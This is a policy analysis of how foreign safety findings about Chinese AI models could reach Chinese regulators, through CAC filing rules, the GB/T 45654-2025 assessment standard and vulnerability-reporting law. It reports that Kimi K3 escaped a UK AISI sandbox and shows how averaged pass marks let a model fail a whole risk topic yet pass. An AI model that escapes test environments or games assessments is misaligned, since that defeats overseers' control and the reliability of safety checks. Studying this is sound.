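# Routes for conveying foreign safety findings about Chinese AI models to Chinese authorities

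## Foreign danger findings and the Chinese bodies that could act on them

Chinese companies publish many of the most capable downloadable AI models. In July 2026 Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. People in other countries run these models on their own machines, and government institutes, security companies and academics outside China examine them. Sometimes they produce a foreign danger finding, a result showing that a Chinese model can cause serious harm or fails to prevent it. The model's developer and the officials with legal power over that developer are in China, so the finding must reach them before they can act on it.

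A route is a body or procedure through which a finding can pass from foreign testers to a Chinese authority. Candidates include the Chinese internet regulator's registration system for AI services, the models' developers, and an association of Chinese AI institutes. Another is the line for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026, according to a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

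### Capabilities, safeguards and incidents

Findings may concern dangerous capabilities, safeguard failures or incidents. A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do, such as writing working attack code, whether or not anyone has used it that way. A safeguard failure occurs when refusals, filters or other controls meant to stop harmful use fail to work. An incident is harm or attempted harm that has occurred in real use of the model.

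All three appear in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, a November 2026 Bloomberg report by Ding and Anderson. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, broke out of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test environment, which is evidence of a capability. Researchers said the same test showed a lack of cybersecurity controls, which is a safeguard failure. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

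Each kind of finding needs different proof. Confirming a capability requires rerunning the test with similar tools and enough computing power. Confirming a safeguard failure may require only the original prompts and a copy of the model. For an incident, the victims hold most of the evidence, and the developer has no record of it if the attacker ran the model on private hardware.

Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sorts risks by the source of harm, using the International AI Safety Report's division into misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks. It considers misuse perhaps the most promising area for early US-China cooperation, with cyber and biological misuse as starting points. A foreign finding about attack code would fall under cyber misuse.

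### What a route must supply

A route has to supply four things:

- someone who receives the finding;
- someone who can check it technically;
- legal authority to act on it;
- a measure that still helps by the time the authority acts.

Several Chinese bodies could share the work of handling a foreign finding. A ministry could receive it, an institute could repeat the test, and a regulator could order the developer to act. But each handover can fail. For example, an institute might confirm a result but lack the power to make the developer open its records.

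In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin argue that some Chinese agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the most experienced specialists work in private research institutes. Those institutes cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models, inspect its internal logs or make it change anything. China also has no specialised central body for AI safety comparable to the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Lee and Hedlin also fault the United States, where no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

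### The limit that open weights set

The last of the four requirements is the hardest to meet for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters ("weights") the developer has published. Anyone can copy, run and alter such a model, and as Webster explained in Transpacifica, nobody can limit its use on someone else's server. A developer might formally comply by removing the files from its main download page, but copies would remain online, so the removal would have no practical effect.

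An authority that accepts a finding about a published model can therefore affect only the developer's hosted services, later releases and general conduct. Chinese law applies most readily to the hosted services. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explained that the binding duties fall on companies that provide generative AI to the public in mainland China. Those duties do not cover a copy on a private server in another country.

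Later releases are easier to change, and developers have changed some of them. Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it opened the weights of GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson connect these moves with signals from the Chinese government, including a proposed export ban, but do not show that foreign findings caused them.

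The commerce and science ministries published that proposal on 16 October 2026, as a draft list of 40 technologies for export control, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights and core private technology of a large model that met any one of three thresholds: 10^26 computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. Other AI technology would be banned from export. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, includes in that group systems with high success rates at executing malicious code, escaping sandboxes (sealed test environments) and replicating themselves. If his description is right, a foreign test of sandbox escape would measure something close to what the ministries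 propose to ban.

However, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that the ministry did not intend the draft to control technology already made public through open-source release (Xie and Huang 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua). New open-source releases of restricted technology would get automatic licences, and access through an app or a programming interface would need no licence. ChinaTalk points out that the draft gives companies a reason to release large models quickly, before the rule becomes final.

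Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases, but adds that the mechanism would let them delay, block or channel future ones. The list was still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an interim duty to register exports already applies, but its scope remains unsettled. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a state-broadcaster account that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for open release.

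Timing is therefore important, because a finding that arrives after a model's weights are published can change only the next model, not the weights that everyone downloads.

### Who controls what

The fullest recent guide to the Chinese side is *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He wrote it after the US and Chinese presidents met in May 2026 and their governments announced an AI dialogue. Sheehan warns that outsiders find the bureaucracy's internal politics and turf wars very hard to understand, and that readers should treat parts of his account as "(informed) speculation". His question also differs slightly from the one a foreign tester faces, because a good head of delegation may not be a good recipient for a technical report.

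The roles below follow his account. The possible uses in the last column are inferences from those roles.

| Body | Role in AI | Possible use for a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces binding AI rules | Act against a hosted service |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy | Bring ministries together |
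| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Leads on industrial uses and co-signs the CAC's rules | Arrange technical checks |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on science and funds major projects | Explain a new kind of risk to leaders |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads global AI diplomacy | Receive a government's message |
| Ministry of Public Security | Handles law enforcement | Investigate misuse inside China |
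| Ministry of State Security | Runs foreign intelligence and takes part in cyber vulnerability testing | Assess a cyber finding |
| Ministry of Commerce | Handles export controls | Delay or refuse a later export |

The CAC has the most direct authority over models. It runs the compulsory registration and pre-release testing of AI services. Two organisations under it, TC260 (the national cybersecurity standards committee) and CNCERT (the cybersecurity emergency response centre), handle much of the technical detail. For most of the past five years, however, the CAC focused mainly on political content.

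The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, and it covers anything from extreme risks to the control of politically sensitive text. A foreign report on "AI safety" therefore needs to specify which danger it describes.

The CAC's concerns have since widened. In 2025 TC260 and CNCERT published a risk framework that gave significant attention to loss of human control, and TC260 now has a working group on AI safety and security. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. A finding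 like the one about Kimi K3 would therefore concern a danger the CAC itself has named. TC260's newer framework also covers sandbox escapes, but Zhao cautions in The Indian Express that it is guidance, not law.

The NDRC's role is less clear. Sheehan understands that China's leaders asked it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared but never announced this. He has heard but cannot confirm that one of its vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group. The visible sign of its coordinating role is that it has been listed as the second signatory of key regulations since mid-2023. Sheehan was also told that the NDRC oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's rough counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

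MIIT works largely through subordinate organisations, such as the research institute CAICT, which carry out testing and certification. It could therefore plausibly handle the technical checking of a foreign finding, but it is unlikely to issue the final order. The science ministry plays only an indirect role in regulation today.

Sheehan barely mentions the commerce ministry, but events suggest that it deserves more attention. In July, the ministry was reported to have led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on their most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. NDRC officials attended. The October draft came from the same ministry, whose spokesperson spoke of preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs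 to exert control over key tech*.

Sheehan thinks the real political power lies with the Communist Party commissions above the ministries. These commissions give direction and approval but seldom deal with regulatory detail. The CAC serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose chairman, Cai Qi, is Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The science ministry houses the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, led by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. The NDRC has links to Ding, Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who once ran it. Sheehan says he does not know how much influence these ties bring.

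### Contact without power, power without contact

In Sheehan's account, the people best placed to deal with Americans often have little real power in the Chinese system, and those with power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with outsiders.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can bind companies and has close access to the top leadership, but it is a party-centred and largely domestic organisation. It dealt extensively with US technology companies in the early 2010s and still hosts an international internet conference, yet Sheehan knows of no extensive experience it has had with foreign officials on technical or regulatory questions. The foreign ministry's arms control department coordinates AI affairs within the ministry, and its head's title reflects that role. A foreign government would therefore know which office to contact, but the department does not regulate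 Chinese developers.

The division has exceptions. The CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the party's foreign affairs commission all sent people to the US-China AI talks of 2024. Senior scientists can also carry a message further than their formal position suggests. Sheehan argued in 2024 that academics have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the US, partly because they fill the government's advisory bodies. He also correctly guessed that Vice Premier He Lifeng would be the natural counterpart of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The two men now lead the AI dialogue, Global Times reported. A vice premier can set ministries to work but is unlikely to be the first person to read a set of test logs.

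Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an incident line would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Lee and Hedlin propose dividing the work among Chinese bodies. The CAC would set safety expectations and the form of reports, technical bodies would develop and validate the tests, the NDRC and industrial agencies would weigh the economic effects, and the commerce ministry would remain in charge of exports. For now, a tester who reaches one of these offices still depends on the others.

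## What Chinese filing and assessment rules let the regulator do

The CAC's power over AI companies rests mainly on two sets of rules, one for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and one for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Both require certain companies to register what they run, a step known as filing, and allow officials to inspect a company and order it to correct a problem. Neither mentions test results from abroad, so how a foreign tester could use the rules is a matter of interpretation. It is also unclear from the texts whether the CAC would use its powers in response to a foreigner's complaint.

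### Filing an algorithm

The CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator jointly issued the earlier rules, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). Despite the title, Article 2 covers algorithms that generate or synthesise content as well as those that rank or recommend it, so a chatbot can fall under the rules too.

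The duty to file applies to services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities". The rules do not define the phrase, but it points to services that could shape what many people think or help them to organise. Filing works as follows:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider reports its name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish.
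2. The CAC's national or provincial office checks whether the materials are complete. If they are, it must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are not, it must explain why.
3. The provider displays the number on its website or app.
4. The provider reports any change within 10 working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

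Under these articles, a company files after launch and officials check for missing papers, not for a dangerous algorithm, so a filing number does not certify safety. Two other articles cover safety. Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment, and Article 28 has the CAC and its partner agencies conduct their own assessments, suggest corrections and set a deadline for them.

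A foreign finding might contradict a company's self-assessment. Article 33 provides for the CAC to cancel a filing if the provider hid relevant circumstances or submitted false materials. An outsider would struggle to show this, because the company must have concealed the danger, not merely missed it, and the tester may never see the self-assessment, which Article 24 lists separately from the information meant for publication.

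### Filing a generative AI service

The CAC and six other agencies issued the 2023 measures. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces an unofficial English translation. Under Article 17, providers whose services have the same public-opinion properties must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The article is one sentence long and does not list the required documents, set a pass mark or a deadline, or give the grounds on which officials may refuse.

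Announcements by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) give more detail on who decides. The most recent is *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November on newly filed services. A company that offers a generative AI service of this kind applies through the CAC's local office and completes its filing with the national office. A company whose product only calls a model that someone else has filed, for example through a programming interface, registers with the local office.

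By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had registered. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The national office completed 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day. At that pace, officials seem unlikely to run long capability tests on each service, though the notice does not describe how they divide their time.

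Under the notice, an application already on the market should display the name of the filed model behind it and the filing or registration number. A foreign tester who finds a problem in a Chinese consumer product can therefore often work out which model is responsible and which company filed it.

### What the assessment measures

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies the detail that Article 17 lacks. TC260 proposed and administers the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, includes an introduction that connects the standard to filing, registration, testing and evaluation. CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard, as did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which are among the companies subject to the test.

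An assessor following the standard reviews documents, training records and logs, interviews staff, and tests the model with questions from three question banks. Under the standard, these banks should be updated at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw unsafe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 judged by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
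| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

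The list does not mention help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control. The closest items are endangering national security and "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". An assessor could put questions about attack code under either item, but a company could meet every minimum without including any. The bank of questions the model should refuse needs to cover only the values and discrimination groups.

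The pass marks also apply to averages across many topics, so a model can fail every question on one topic and still pass. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on one of the values risks, and the model fails all 50 but answers everything else correctly. If the sample has the same mix of questions as the bank, 97.5% of the answers pass, well above the required 90%. Similarly, 20 questions on one risk make up 4% of a refusal bank of 500, so a model that refused none of them could still reach a refusal rate of 96%.

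A foreign test result and a Chinese filing result can therefore seem to conflict even when both are correct. The foreign tester may have spent weeks on one dangerous capability, while the Chinese assessor sampled answers across 31 risks. A company would not address the foreign finding by citing its filing.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. A tester who runs downloaded weights without the company's filters sees the same kind of output. If the downloaded version matches the filed one, the tester's result is relevant to what the 90% requirement measures.

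Several other clauses concern security in the ordinary sense. Providers must check their code for vulnerabilities, inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) and watch for malicious inputs. These clauses protect the model and its users from attackers, but they do not require providers to test whether the model would help someone attack a third party.

GB/T marks a standard as recommended rather than compulsory, although this standard's role in filing gives companies a strong reason to follow it. CSET considers it unclear how far the stricter requirements can be enforced, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the question-set sizes and the two refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods.

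CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, wrote in its 2026 report on AI safety governance (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*) that safety testing was becoming more difficult and that traditional management methods were a poor fit. This might make some officials more willing to consider a method from abroad, but the report's preface does not propose accepting foreign results.

### Services abroad, private models and published weights

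Both sets of rules apply only where there is a service in mainland China. Article 2 of the 2023 measures covers the use of generative AI to provide services to the public there, and expressly excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a service, so a company cannot avoid the measures by offering mainland customers that access instead of a chatbot.

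The consequences differ according to how a company distributes its model:

- A chatbot open to the mainland public falls within the measures, and it must file if it has the public-opinion properties.
- A service offered only to customers abroad falls outside them, even if a Chinese company runs it.
- A model that a company uses only internally also falls outside, however dangerous it is.
- Published weights are harder to place, because the measures do not mention them.

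On an ordinary reading, putting model weights online does not by itself provide a service that generates content for the public. The duties in the measures also suit someone who runs a service, since they concern user agreements, complaints, monitoring and suspension, none of which a developer can apply to a copy on someone else's computer. The CAC could still argue for a broader reading, because the people who download the weights will use them to generate content.

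The measures can still apply when a company uses the same model to run a public service. A developer that publishes weights often runs a public chatbot on the same model, and it has duties under the measures for that chatbot. Any other company that uses those weights in a service for the mainland public also becomes a provider. A finding about one popular open-weight model could therefore concern many providers in China, including some that had never tested the model themselves.

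Models that run on phones are a partial exception to the problem of copies, because the provider keeps a connection to them that a developer lacks when weights are on a private server. Under a section on such models in the CSET translation, the provider must correct security vulnerabilities promptly, for example by sending patches to users' devices, and must repeatedly remind users who have not installed major updates. Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 ran on phones.

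Article 20 of the measures lets the CAC notify other bodies to take technical measures against a service from outside the mainland that breaks Chinese rules. The measures have no matching provision for Chinese models that might cause harm elsewhere. The commerce ministry's draft export list would partly fill this gap.

### Complaints, inspections and penalties

Where the rules do apply, a finding could engage several articles, which differ between the two texts.

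| Action | 2022 algorithm rules | 2023 generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to the provider | Article 22: the provider must handle complaints from users and the public | Article 15: the provider must handle complaints and give feedback on the outcome |
| Complain to an authority | Article 30: any organisation or individual may do so | Article 18: users may do so |
| Inspect the provider | Article 28: the provider must keep records and cooperate | Article 19: the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help |
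| Correct the problem | Article 28: officials suggest corrections and set a deadline | Article 14: the provider must stop illegal output, adjust the model and report to the authorities |
| Punish the provider | Article 31: warning, correction order, suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Article 21: penalties under other laws or, where those are silent, warning, correction order and suspension of the service |

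Neither text requires a complainant to be Chinese or to live in China. Read literally, "any organization or individual" in Article 30 includes a foreign university, a security company or a government testing body. Article 18 of the later measures refers only to users, but Article 22 defines these as organisations and individuals that use a generative AI service to generate content, which would include a foreign institute that had tested the company's chatbot.

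An institute that had only run the weights on its own machines would have a weaker claim, because it had used a model rather than a service. It could rely on Article 30 instead, but would have to identify a breach of the 2022 algorithm rules, which cover generated content in less detail. The simplest solution is to repeat at least part of the test on the hosted service before complaining.

A right to complain falls well short of a procedure for handling foreign findings. Neither text provides for a report from a foreign government or tester, names an office to receive one, or sets a format for test evidence. Article 6 of the 2023 measures encourages international exchange and cooperation in general terms but does not mention safety findings. A government using Article 30 would be filing the same kind of complaint as a customer, so it might reasonably prefer a diplomatic channel.

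The authority also has few duties to a complainant. Under Article 30, the department that receives a complaint must handle it promptly and according to law, but it has no fixed deadline or stated duty to report back. The provider has a clearer duty to respond than the regulator does. Inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential, so the foreign tester might not get any technical confirmation even if the complaint succeeds.

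Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to correct it and report it to the authorities, which gives foreign findings a less obvious route to the regulator. If a foreign tester told the company about such content and the company accepted the result, the company would have to report it. The CAC would then not have to treat a foreigner as the source. But this depends on the company agreeing that the content was illegal, which it has reason to dispute.

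The CAC appears to use its powers over AI products on a large scale. *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI applications. The number of deletions suggests that much of this was content enforcement. The campaign shows that the regulator can act against companies, but gives little reason to expect it to act as quickly on a disputed technical result from abroad.

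### Wider concerns and the texts that carry them

The emphasis on content dates back to the first AI rules. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that the assessments under the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes aimed to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and to protect certain economic and social rights. Extreme risks were still a minor concern in policy at that time.

In July 2024, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership issued a document that called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan noted that this call came after food and drug safety and biosecurity, in a part about threats to the public, while the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He inferred that the leadership had large-scale dangers in mind, but wrote that exactly which ones remained unclear.

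Sheehan reported that by 2026 the CAC and its subordinate bodies were also targeting psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks, and practical risks from agents. The filing system has begun to reflect some of these concerns. The CAC's November notice counted a human-like interaction service among the new filings, and special rules for such services had taken effect in July. Cyber misuse is still not on the list of 31 risks.

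The Cybersecurity Law, which the 2023 measures cite as part of their legal basis, has covered AI since its amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The law is binding, but this article mostly assigns tasks to the state. It sets no test for models, places no specific duty on providers and gives complainants no rights. It could help with a foreign finding indirectly, because a ministry could cite it as authority for new rules on dangerous capabilities.

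The AI Safety Governance Framework goes much further in content but has much less legal force. Sheehan describes version 2.0, which TC260 and CNCERT published in September 2025, as a roadmap for new technical standards. That version and the September 2026 edition, which covers sandbox escapes, are both guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from them.

The documents that best describe the dangers a foreign tester would report are also the least binding. The 2022 rules and the 2023 measures bind companies but focus on content. The national standard has practical force through filing but omits the dangers that foreign institutes test for most. A framework category could become enforceable if TC260 turned it into a standard and the CAC used that standard in filing. A statute could make it enforceable more directly. The NDRC called for faster work on an AI law in July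 2026, according to Merits & Tree, but until one passes, a tester has to fit a finding into the existing articles.

### Worked example: a filed model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a foreign institute finds that a Chinese model writes working code for breaking into company networks when asked directly. The developer has filed the model, offers it to the mainland public through a chatbot, and has published its weights.

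The institute first has to connect its result to the filed service. It finds the model's name and filing number, puts the same requests to the chatbot and records the answers. Using the chatbot makes the institute a user under the 2023 measures. If the chatbot refuses the requests and only the downloaded model answers them, the case is much weaker, because the company can say its service works as the rules require.

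Next the institute has to name a breach. Article 4 of the measures forbids content that endangers national security and content that other laws prohibit. The Cybersecurity Law bans supplying programs or tools made specially for breaking into networks, so the institute could argue that the model's output falls under that ban. The company could reply that security staff use similar code to test their own defences. The outcome would probably depend on how specific the code was and whether the model produced it for a named target. The measures don't settle this, and the procedure could stop here if officials accepted the company's reply.

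If the code counts as illegal content, Article 14 applies most directly. The company must stop the output, adjust the model through further training and report to the authorities. The same article requires the provider to warn, restrict or cut off users who employ the service for illegal activities. That requirement would apply if criminals had used the chatbot, but not in this example, because the institute was only running a test.

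The institute can then complain to the CAC under Article 18, or under Article 30 of the algorithm rules. The CAC may inspect the company under Article 19 and demand technical help. But the filing standard would give its inspectors little guidance, because repeating the usual test might not include any questions about attack code. They would have to rerun the institute's prompts or design their own test, perhaps with CNCERT. The measures allow such testing but do not require it.

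If the inspectors confirmed the result, the CAC could order a correction under Article 21, provided no other law set the penalty. It could suspend the service if the company refused or the circumstances were serious. Chatbot users in mainland China would then get a safer model or lose access to the service. The order would not cover a separate service for customers abroad, although the company might choose to update both. People who had already downloaded the weights could still use them to produce the attack code, and the measures give the CAC no way to recall those copies or warn the people who have them.

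## Reporting to the developer or to a vulnerability database

A foreign tester who does not know which ministry to approach can write to the model's developer instead. If the finding counts as a vulnerability (a flaw in a product that an attacker can exploit), Chinese law requires the developer to report it to MIIT within two days. But the rules date from 2021 and cover ordinary software and hardware, so much of what foreign institutes test for in AI models probably falls outside them.

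### The developer's duties

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules on vulnerabilities in "network products" in July 2021, and they took effect that September. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list them as part of China's cybersecurity framework. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, set out who owes what. A company that supplies a software product must:

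- keep a channel open for reports of flaws, and keep a log of them for at least six months;
- check a suspected flaw immediately, assess the harm and fix it in good time;
- report the flaw to MIIT's platform within two days;
- tell the supplier of any component that contains the flaw;
- tell users and downstream manufacturers about the flaw and the remedy, with technical help if they need it.

According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the report to MIIT gives the product's name, model and version, the technical features of the flaw, and the harm it could do. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or whose violation has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

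These duties apply regardless of the finder's nationality. As translated in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, Article 6 encourages organisations and individuals to report flaws to the provider, and providers to reward those who do.

The duty to tell downstream users could matter a great deal for open-weight models, because the CAC's generative AI measures contain no similar requirement. The developer would have to warn people who had downloaded the model if the defect counted as a vulnerability and the published model counted as a product.

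Commentators disagree about who else must report. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. In Duan and Xie's summary, however, the two-day duty falls on product providers, and the rules only encourage others to report. Practice may be stricter than the text. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, note that regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that others maintain.

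### Limits on what Chinese researchers may send back

Organisations and individuals that look for, collect or publish flaws may not give undisclosed information about a flaw to anyone overseas except the product's provider. They may not publish before the provider has dealt with the flaw, unless they first assess it jointly with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then handle publication. They also may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made for exploiting the flaw.

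A tester in London can still write to a developer in Hangzhou, but these rules could stop a Chinese institute from replying. If the institute confirms a foreign test result and finds a second, related flaw that the authorities treat as a vulnerability, it cannot tell its foreign counterpart about that flaw until someone has disclosed it. Duan and Xie list the overseas ban among the duties of researchers and publishers, not those of providers, so the developer has more freedom to reply, though a cautious legal department might still advise against it.

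Foreign institutes with Chinese staff or partners have another reason to be careful. When the rules came out, legal and security experts told Dark Reading that the rules would probably discourage research even by Chinese citizens living abroad (*China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers*, 2021).

### Four databases and their owners

MIIT shares the reports it receives with CNCERT and an information centre under the Ministry of Public Security. All three run their own platforms, and the Ministry of State Security runs a fourth. The table draws on Cary and Del Rosso, and on Duan and Xie.

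| Platform | Who runs it | Where its reports come from |
|---|---|---|
| NVDB | MIIT's cybersecurity bureau | Compulsory reports from product providers, and voluntary ones |
| CNVD | CNCERT | Voluntary reports, partner databases and MIIT |
| CNNVD | The 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security | Supporting security companies and voluntary reports |
| Notification centre's platform | Ministry of Public Security | Voluntary reports and MIIT |

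A foreigner could not easily report to MIIT directly. In 2023 its platform admitted only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. CNVD and CNNVD are more open. Bitsight's *Red Vulns Rising* describes quick, apparently automatic registration with an email address, but that account is about reading the databases and doesn't cover how their staff would treat a foreign submission.

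CNCERT routinely checks reports and passes them on. The vulnerability database CNVD collected 420 vulnerabilities, 228 of them high-risk, in the week of 11 to 17 November 2024, according to its weekly report. CNVD had CNCERT's regional branches verify and handle 1,176 cases that affected important local bodies, and sent 22 cases involving central ministries to a higher coordinating authority. These were flaws in identifiable systems, which a technician can confirm by testing. Checking a claim that a model gives real help with a biological weapon would need different specialists.

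CNCERT also has incident-response agreements with at least 31 national emergency teams abroad, according to Cary and Del Rosso's count, although it does not publish the list. A foreign AI institute could in principle ask its own country's team to forward a finding to CNCERT.

### The link to state security

Many foreign testers would hesitate to use any of these platforms because of where their reports may go. CNVD distributes vulnerability data to partner organisations that are supposed to use it to protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that one of these partners is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security. A flaw that a developer reports to MIIT can therefore pass to CNCERT and then to an intelligence service. Cary told The Record that a US equivalent would be compulsory reporting to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, with the CIA and the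 NSA as its partners on the database.

The evidence that Chinese intelligence uses such reports for hacking comes mostly from patterns in public data. Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* compared CNNVD with its US counterpart in 2017. The Chinese database was generally more up to date but lagged on some of the most dangerous flaws, and the company concluded that the ministry probably assessed those for its own operations before publication. *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2018) then found that CNNVD had changed the original publication dates of at least 267 of the delayed entries, which made an innocent explanation for the delays harder to believe.

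By 2022 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was stating as fact in *China's Cyber Capabilities* that the ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that 151 companies supply the ministry with at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. They calculated these vulnerability totals from the minimum each company must deliver to keep its membership, not from a count of actual deliveries.

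How much of this applies to an AI finding depends on what the tester sends. An intelligence service would gain little from a prompt that gets round a chatbot's refusals if the model's weights are public, because the service could remove the refusals itself. Software that helps a model attack real networks would be more useful to it.

The test logs probably pose the greatest danger. Capable models can discover unknown flaws in other companies' software, and the log of a cyber test might describe one. According to Cary and Del Rosso, companies must report flaws in products they use as well as in those they make. A tester who sent a developer the full log could therefore start the two-day deadline for reporting an unrepaired flaw in, say, a common web server. The tester could warn the server's maker first and wait for a repair, or delete that part of the log. Waiting leaves less time before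 the next model release, and deleting part of the log makes the result harder for the developer to check.

Foreign companies that have reported to MIIT have gained little from doing so. One told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its own products to the industrial database but received none of the reports that others had made about its products. CNVD's section on industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022, which led the two researchers to suspect that MIIT was not passing reports on to manufacturers. This matters less for a finding sent directly to a Chinese AI developer, because the developer already has it.

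### Whether dangerous behaviour is a vulnerability

The international catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), mostly leaves out model behaviour. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts, poisoned training data and data leakage look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition, and that entries should concern the software around a model. This position serves NVIDIA's interests, since it publishes models. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, agrees in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that such attacks fall outside the existing categories, but wants to modernise information sharing to cover them.

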